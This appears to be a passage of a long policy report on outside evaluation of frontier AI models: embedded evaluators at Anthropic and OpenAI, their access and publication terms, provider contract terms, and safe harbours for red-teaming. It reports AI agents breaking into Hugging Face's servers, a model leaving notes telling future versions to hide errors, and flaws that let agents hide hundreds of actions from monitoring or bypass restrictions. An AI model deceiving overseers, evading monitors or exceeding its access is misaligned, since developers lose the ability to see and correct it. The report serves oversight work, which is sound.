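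AISI's response to its own incident is a reasonable model for both providers and evaluators. It first published a report on what had happened. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and three weeks later it published its investigation of the model's behaviour. A provider deciding whether to let an evaluator resume testing can check claims like these, and other evaluators can learn from them.

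A pause can also leave the public less protected if the provider keeps releasing models during it. Customers may assume a new model has been through the usual outside cyber tests. The provider should tell them if it hasn't, and should be prepared to delay the release if its own tests suggest the model is much more capable than the last one.

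## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things that no test of a model would reveal, such as whether staff follow the company's safety procedures. But the company has to grant access, and it usually helps decide what the evaluator may read and publish. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators about as much access as an employee has. Anthropic has come fairly close to this with one evaluator, while OpenAI has signed much narrower agreements with four.

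### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of his plan required other companies or governments to cooperate, but Anthropic could take the first step alone. In a social media post quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, he promised "third-party evaluators with permanent, employee-level access to our systems".

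According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The alignment assessments would cover the training process as well as finished models.

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the plan would give evaluators a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared this to banking, where a regulator's supervisors work alongside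 a bank's staff. The comparison is too favourable to Anthropic, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't ask them to leave.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. He called "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and wrote, "we will do the same". He didn't say how long evaluators would stay or what they could publish, though "the same" most naturally refers to what Amodei had just described. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. It also said that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, which already suggested a series of separate projects rather than a permanent presence.

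### Earlier work inside the companies

Evaluators had done some work like this before. In March, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's list of publications.

Evaluators also tested models from outside, sometimes on terms that let the company control publication. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model through its API, along with a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR therefore had better technical access than any customer, but it was less free to write about what it found. It disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

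After the Hugging Face incident, METR and a second nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. They had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they thought the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

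OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They praised the access they eventually got. They also worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and acknowledged that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers can't tell how much it changed the result. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators understand that their privileged position "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so openly.

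### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood also piloted a deeper form of access that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for signs of misalignment. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, a Singaporean news service.

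They found several new vulnerabilities. An agent could have used one to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. Another might have let agents running in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, get around security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions. If an agent can hide hundreds of actions, a monitoring log with no suspicious entries is weaker evidence that it behaved well.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Similarly, after AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, it could not properly test OpenAI's final configuration. The evaluators had tested the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot, so their findings may not describe the current system well.

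OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, which was all METR and Redwood had agreed to publish. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that the evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations and had not designed the pilot to give the public a full picture of the monitoring system.

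OpenAI had a good reason to keep some details private, because a precise description of a gap in the monitoring could help an attacker or an agent exploit it. But that doesn't justify keeping the redactions themselves secret, since a note that a passage is missing doesn't reveal what the passage contained. Readers of the summary had no independent way to learn whether OpenAI had removed anything from it.

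### Negotiations over publication

By early October the companies and several evaluators were discussing what the September pledges would mean in practice. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

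The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to observe the embedded teams as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That rule would be reasonable for individuals but harmful if it applied to whole organisations, because few have the expertise for this work. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

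Employees are less likely to tell an evaluator about a safety problem when a colleague is listening. In its own proposal, published on 14 October, METR asked companies to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. In September, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

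Both companies disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models worked. This confirms Reuters' description for at least one group of evaluators.

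OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That doesn't match the terms of the summer pilot. METR and Redwood noted that they had been able to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, so OpenAI may have been describing its usual practice and treating the pilot as an exception. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but in a safety evaluation the confidential information may be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

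### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to another Reuters report on CNA. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

The first two exclusions are easy to defend, since customers and lawyers have their own claims to confidentiality. The third is harder to judge, because a model's architecture is among a company's most valuable secrets but can affect safety. For example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make its behaviour harder to monitor. METR might be able to detect the effects of such a design without knowing the cause.

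Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. If METR reported that a safeguard often fails and Anthropic redacted the evidence, for example, METR could say that the redaction makes its conclusion look less well supported than it is. Anthropic could still insist on the redaction, but it would have to defend it publicly.

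Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in mid-October the two companies were still working out what Faculty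 could see and how it would report.

The tiers let a company get to know an evaluator before giving it more access. Approval before publication is also easier to defend for work on biological weapons than on most other subjects, because a careless detail could help someone build one. But Anthropic decides who moves up a tier. A first-tier evaluator that wants more access has a reason to avoid annoying the company, and if it writes something damaging, Anthropic can refuse to let it publish. The arrangement with METR resembles what Amodei promised in September. First-tier evaluators get less than he promised, since he had said evaluators would publish without editorial control.

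### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the project, these could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

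Apollo's is the most detailed agreement. Six of its researchers are to work within OpenAI for four months and study subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. thezvi quotes the announcements by Apollo and OpenAI, which list four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
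3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo plans to publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It also promised relevant training data and records of behaviour that its monitors had flagged. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo should be able to see a model's reasoning and the rewards it received during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This access provides much better evidence than a public API does. For example, it might show that a model concealed a mistake during training and was rewarded for it.

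OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information would be unfavourable. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding the relevant log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken employees, but it also gives an employee's account little weight in a public report unless OpenAI supports it.

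METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. It can query checkpoints and read both monitoring records and records of what the model did during training. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

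Transluce, a research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs in the later stages of training. thezvi reports that the engagement lasts six weeks and that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect decisions to release them. Learning this would be valuable because even a good test doesn't protect anyone if the company releases the model regardless of the result.

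Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI said that the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi says this looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its project is less about giving the public an independent account of them. thezvi also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

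The following table compares the summer pilot, METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The pilot covered only the internal monitoring system | Anthropic says evaluators it already knows control their methods and criteria | Apollo and OpenAI agree on the claims, models and periods in advance |
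| What evaluators may see | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI devices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints and training records; OpenAI can withhold some material |
| Which staff they may interview | Some technical staff | Amodei promised direct access to employees | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
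| Who controls publication | The parties agreed on a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on staff conversations |
| Whether evaluators may disclose redactions | Not independently | Yes, and METR can challenge them publicly | Yes, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Critics objected most to the limits on which employees evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator may not know that a dataset exists until someone mentions it. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches the Apollo team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other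 employees, but an employee still couldn't raise a concern privately without the company knowing first.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The limits on staff worried people more because a few weeks earlier, on 1 October, OpenAI had confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*), and that the conduct included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

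They gave their own account on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

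Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Wang warned that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

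OpenAI responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it wanted to keep the matter private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

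OpenAI and the researchers agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of the matter, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules or did their jobs. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it claims they mishandled, so outsiders can't check the claim. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and they have an interest in how people see their dismissal. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct.

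Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November, so the worst of what he feared has not happened. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who read that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR has good reason to be careful with Apollo, especially if the company never explained what the colleague did wrong. OpenAI's approved list may help a little, because employees on it know that the company has authorised them to talk, but it doesn't help employees who aren't on it.

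### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke said publicly that OpenAI took Apollo's assessment to cover one part of one model's training. El Badil reported the disagreement, along with Nightingale's complaint that evaluators were getting less access than OpenAI had announced.

OpenAI's November announcement does not settle the matter. OpenAI promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which implies more than one model, but it didn't name them or say who would select them. Apollo had also accepted that its access would cover only specific models and periods, so OpenAI could argue that it was applying those limits.

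Even under the narrow reading, it would be hard for Apollo to do what the announcement described. The first of the four claims is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, but training has several stages and a problem can arise in any of them. UA.News cites an example from OpenAI's research in which GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator that examined a different part of the training might miss such behaviour completely. It could truthfully report that it found nothing wrong in the part it saw, but that would be weak evidence about the rest.

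Apollo's reports are to list the questions it couldn't assess, which gives it an important protection. If OpenAI keeps to the narrow reading, Apollo can tell readers which claims it had to leave open. That would limit the damage from a misleading report, but Apollo still wouldn't have the evidence to assess those claims.

Whether this counts as a withdrawal depends on the original agreement. If that agreement only ever covered this part of the training, Apollo has lost nothing it was entitled to, and the complaint is that the announcement overstated the arrangement to the public.

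### A first step or a retreat from the pledge

There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow pilots. Thezvi acknowledges that OpenAI signed these agreements voluntarily, and he considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable. Although the summer pilot involved only two researchers for three weeks, they found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The Hugging Face investigators discovered that broad access is less useful when evaluators don't have time to use it. Six people with four months and four specific claims may well reach firmer conclusions than they would with permission to look at everything.

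Publication terms have improved too. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, but Apollo now can. Access can also grow as evaluators and companies get used to each other. METR had one person working on Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March and six people with employee-like access in October. Apollo described its pilot as an ambitious first step toward broader rights.

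These arguments support running the pilots, but they don't show that OpenAI is keeping its promise. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list, and the one that most requires someone inside the company. More time for Apollo to study subversion, or for Goodfire to study training runs, would not fill this gap. The projects are also short, and assessors can't read the company's internal messages, where staff are likely to discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report.

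The lack of agreed standards is OpenAI's best defence, but it didn't stop Anthropic from giving METR much broader access a month earlier, and Anthropic's trade secrets are presumably as valuable as OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that several AI companies signed in September, but thezvi notes that it didn't mention Altman's promise. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. He asked colleagues why there was anything to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

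In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic has not fully kept its pledge either. He suggests that full access is expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing discreditable to hide, because it still has intellectual property to protect. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary promises are not enough. On 30 November he proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

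OpenAI's agreements give outsiders more than they had in June, but so far they are a retreat from what Altman promised. They could still become a first step, since OpenAI has planned follow-on work with Transluce for early 2027 and discussed a broader monitoring assessment with METR. Either would be evidence of progress if it happened on the announced terms. An agreement that let an evaluator choose whom to interview and check whether the company follows its own safety rules would be better evidence.

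## What contracts and published policies promise

METR and Apollo negotiated what they would see inside the companies and what they could publish. Most people who test AI models have to accept the provider's standard terms, which give the provider wide freedom to remove features and give customers few rights beyond the right to leave.

### Changing or ending a service

Businesses that use OpenAI's API agree that the company may update its services. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI promises to email the customer. The customer can then leave with 30 days' notice, but must decide within five business days. This right doesn't cover beta or trial features. The clause dates from May 2025 or earlier, and ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, found it still in place in August 2026.

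If OpenAI's 3 June notice about Evals counted as notice of such a reduction, customers had until 10 June to use this right. Few could have found out by then how well their tests worked in Promptfoo. An engineer who relied on Evals may not have seen an email sent to the account's owner.

Leaving can also be expensive. OpenAI doesn't normally refund fees. Under the May 2025 text, a customer who has committed to a minimum spend owes the unpaid part as soon as the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". If a company has paid $40,000 of a $100,000 commitment when a tool it needs disappears, it could end the agreement and argue that losing the tool was sufficient cause. If that argument failed, it would owe the remaining $60,000.

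Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic doesn't promise to keep any particular feature or to refund them if it removes one. It can also suspend access because of a security risk, a suspected breach of its rules, a legal prohibition or a material increase in the cost of providing the service, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI's grounds for suspending business customers are narrower and don't include cost.

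In its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI promises consumers notice and a refund of anything prepaid and unused if it discontinues its services. Its standard business terms don't include this promise. OpenAI doesn't specify how much notice it will give consumers, and the refund may not apply if it removes one feature from a subscription that otherwise continues. Google's consumer terms let it close any service, though it says it will try to give reasonable notice and a way to retrieve data, according to ConductAtlas' *Service Modification and Discontinuation*. An Anthropic clause, apparently from its consumer terms, disclaims liability for "any suspension or discontinuation", according to ConductAtlas' *No Liability for Service Changes or Discontinuation*.

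### What a customer could claim

A business that lost a safety tool would first have to show that the provider broke the contract. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects", so customers would have had a reasonable claim if it had switched off Evals a month before the announced date. Customers who found that a documented setting for reasoning summaries had returned nothing since March might also have one, if the fault was serious enough to count as material. OpenAI would have 30 days to fix the fault before customers could end the agreement on that ground.

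A scheduled closure is much harder to challenge. OpenAI can change the documentation to announce the shutdown, and the contract's remedy for reduced functionality is to let the customer leave. Anthropic's customers have an even weaker case, since Anthropic provides its services "as is" and gives no comparable warranty.

Even a customer who proved a breach might recover little. For example, a business that paid its provider $50,000 over the past year might spend $80,000 to replace a testing tool that disappeared without notice. It might also lose a contract worth $500,000 in profit because of a fault the old tests would have caught.

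Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude lost profits, so the business could not normally claim the $500,000. It could try to recover the $80,000 replacement cost from OpenAI as a direct loss, but the agreement limits most claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, in this case $50,000. Anthropic has the same limit and also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, so the business might recover none of the $80,000. OpenAI limits consumers' claims to 12 months' payments for the service or $100, whichever is greater.

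OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so people who use a customer's product can't sue under it. A patient who got bad advice from a hospital's chatbot couldn't sue OpenAI under the agreement for removing the hospital's testing tool.

The limits on damages help providers keep prices low. A developer who pays a few hundred dollars for an API can build a product worth millions, and no provider could insure every such product at that price. Providers might also launch fewer experimental tools if closing one exposed them to large claims. These are good reasons to exclude lost profits, but they do little to justify withholding a customer's test records, which are cheap to return.

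Large buyers can get better terms. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for government customers. It adds a proportional refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has bought, and drops the clause that makes unpaid minimum commitments due immediately. OpenAI must also keep providing the service during a dispute. That OpenAI accepted these terms suggests they are workable, at least for a customer as valuable as the US government.

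### Notice periods for models and tools

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish policies on how much warning they give before they retire a model, service or feature. OpenAI's minimum notice period depends on the kind of model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets one minimum for all publicly released models. Google Cloud keeps deprecated services and features available for at least the period set in its terms of service, but excludes anything that has not reached general availability.

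| Provider | What it is retiring | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | Six months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | Three months |
| OpenAI | Preview models | Possibly as little as two weeks |
| OpenAI | Features such as Evals | None stated |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | 60 days |
| Google Cloud | Services and features covered by its deprecation policy | Set by contract |
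| Google Cloud | Features not yet generally available | None under the policy |

OpenAI's minimums therefore don't protect the users of a testing tool. Evals customers got about 180 days' notice, close to what OpenAI promises for its main models, but OpenAI had not committed to that. On 7 May, OpenAI announced restrictions on fine-tuning and excluded organisations that had never used the feature the same day. Even the minimums that do apply have an exception for safety and compliance. That is reasonable if a model turns out to be dangerous, but the policy doesn't require OpenAI to explain why it is using the exception.

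Beta features are even riskier. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim any warranty that a beta service will be uninterrupted or that customers' data won't be lost. New testing tools often start as betas, so a cautious customer would keep a copy of the tests from the first day.

Google Cloud's platform terms have long generally required Google to give at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless it supplies a materially similar replacement. In June 2025 Google gave users of one software module a year to move, but users of the first two versions of Imagen, its image generator, only three months, according to Google's *Vertex AI の生成 AI の非推奨*. Newer versions of Imagen were available, which may explain the difference.

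Providers can also shorten these periods. Anthropic now gives customers 60 days' notice, but what appears to be an older version of its *Model Deprecations* policy generally promised at least six months. That version also guaranteed that each new model would stay available until a set date at least a year after launch.

### When a public promise is binding

A customer has a claim against a provider that breaks a contractual duty, but may have only a reason to complain if the provider breaks a public promise. It isn't always obvious which kind of commitment a notice policy is.

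OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum. A customer could argue that the notice policy is part of OpenAI's public documentation, which the services must match under the warranty. OpenAI could answer that the warranty covers how the services work, not when the company retires them. It could also point to its exception for safety and compliance, though it has given no public reason for the shorter notice. The customer's argument is reasonable, but I doubt many businesses would pay for arbitration to test it.

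Anthropic's policy gives customers weaker rights. The company promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but its contract lets it drop a customer with 30 days' notice. The contract doesn't list the deprecation policy as part of the agreement, so if the two conflicted, a customer would probably have to rely on the contract.

US courts sometimes enforce a promise outside a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. But it is hard to show that relying on a web page was reasonable when the page contains broad exceptions and the company can rewrite it. Customers who need six months' notice should get it written into their order form. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form prevails over the standard terms.

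### Anthropic's promise to preserve old models

Anthropic has made an unusual promise to keep the weights of models it no longer offers. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every publicly released model, as well as future models used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists.

A provider that keeps a model's weights can make the model available again, perhaps to a researcher who doubts an important published result and wants to replicate it. Anthropic acknowledged that retiring models restricts research on them and said it was exploring ways to keep some publicly available.

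But Anthropic didn't promise to let anyone use the preserved models. A researcher who wanted to run one would need the company's permission, just as an evaluator does for an unreleased model. Outsiders also can't check that the weights still exist. The weights alone may not be enough to test a product, since the results can also depend on its filters, hidden instructions and supporting software, which the commitment doesn't mention.

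Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. Its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* also mentions limited capacity. These are good reasons not to keep every old model running for millions of customers, but weaker reasons not to run one for a week for a few researchers, who could pay for the computing time.

### Publishing results and building rival tools

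Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic own the text that the models generate for them, and the companies' main business terms don't generally forbid customers from publishing test results. However, businesses that use OpenAI's services need its permission to make public statements about the agreement or their relationship with the company. Publishing a benchmark score probably doesn't count as such a statement, but a customer who wants to complain publicly about losing a tool might need to be careful.

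Google is stricter about some experimental products. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use them only for testing and forbid showing their output to a third party without Google's permission. A tester could therefore find a dangerous answer and be unable to publish it. Google exempts many models on its main platform for businesses, including Gemini 3.1 Pro in an April 2026 version of the terms, so the rule mostly affects less prominent products.

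All three providers have also restricted the use of their services to build competitors. Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), since updated, banned the development of competing models.

OpenAI's version could affect anyone who tries to replace a withdrawn safety tool. Its business customers may not use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with its products, except for classifiers that they don't distribute. Suppose researchers ask an OpenAI model to label a million comments, then use the labels to train a classifier as a free successor to Perspective. OpenAI could say that the classifier competes with its own moderation model. The researchers could use the classifier themselves, but publishing it might breach the agreement. They could avoid the problem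 by using human labels or a model whose licence permits this use.

### What unapproved testers risk

A tester who works without a provider's permission faces more risk than a customer who loses a tool. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", but testing whether those measures work requires trying to bypass them. The agreement also bans "model extraction or stealing attacks", which seems to cover the method that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used to recover part of a model, unless OpenAI had given permission.

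The most likely consequence for a tester is losing the account. Google staff may review prompts that Google's systems flag and ask the customer to explain them, but the company warns that repeated or severe abuse can lead to suspension. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the film artist Reid Southen after he investigated whether its product reproduced images from copyrighted films. A suspension can end a study halfway through, and the tester may also lose access for unrelated work.

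OpenAI's exclusion of indirect losses protects the company when it closes a tool, but it doesn't protect a customer whose testing breaches the ban on bypassing safeguards. If someone else sues OpenAI because of the breach, the customer may have to cover the cost.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act adds some uncertainty, because it forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to obtain certain information doesn't violate the act just by obtaining it for an improper purpose. This helps a tester with a valid account, though the court left open how much contractual limits matter. A tester who opens a new account after a suspension is in a weaker position. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security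 research, but a company can still sue. A test for racial bias also may not count as security research.

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute poses another risk, because it prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that a jailbreak does this. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because it thought researchers' difficulties came from other sources, such as companies' terms.

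### The safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments to people who do safety research in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The legal commitment is not to sue them for this research, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for it.

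The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal who asks how to make a weapon can look exactly like a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could either let independent organisations, such as universities, decide which researchers should have protected accounts, or explain suspensions and provide a fair appeal. The first option would be better for a company's critics, who have little reason to trust the company to judge their good faith. More than 100 people had signed an open letter supporting the proposals when it appeared in March 2024, and the total later passed 350.

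*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) covers what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report, so that a company can reproduce the problem, and disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs and protect the people who use them. It also proposes a shared system for sending reports to multiple companies, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Without such a system, a researcher has to find the right contact at every company and accept each one's rules.

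OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta offered security researchers some legal protection in early 2024, according to Longpre and Kapoor's group. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The companies may have widened these programmes since then. OpenAI's consumer terms from January 2026 still ban users from bypassing safeguards and contain no exception for research, so a tester needs protection from a separate policy or written permission.

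A safe harbour also wouldn't prevent most withdrawals. It protects people who test systems they can already access, so a company that fully honoured it could still close Evals or hide a model's reasoning.

### Access between rival companies

Competitors have the expertise to test each other's models, but they are the customers a provider trusts least. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its API. Notebookcheck's account of the report quotes Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty as saying that OpenAI engineers had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic considered this a breach of its ban on building competing products. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to internal tools to compare its coding, creative writing and safety with those of other models.

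According to *Wired*, Nulty also said that Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which he called standard practice in the industry. Anthropic didn't explain how this would work. Later that month the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier in the summer. Because of that timing, the results show that such access is possible but not whether Anthropic kept its promise after the cut-off.

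OpenAI is probably the only party that could try to enforce the exception, and its case would be weak. Anthropic's terms require a signed amendment to change the contract, and a spokesperson's remark to a journalist isn't one. OpenAI could argue that the remark was express approval for a particular use, but Anthropic could still end the agreement with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's customers and the public have no claim, though they might benefit most from a competitor's tests. A written agreement could fix some of these problems by naming the permitted tests and who may run them, and by letting a third party decide whether a particular use is evaluation or product development. The two are hard to separate, because a company that finds a weakness in a rival's model will naturally check its own for the same weakness.

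### Terms that would make a withdrawal contestable

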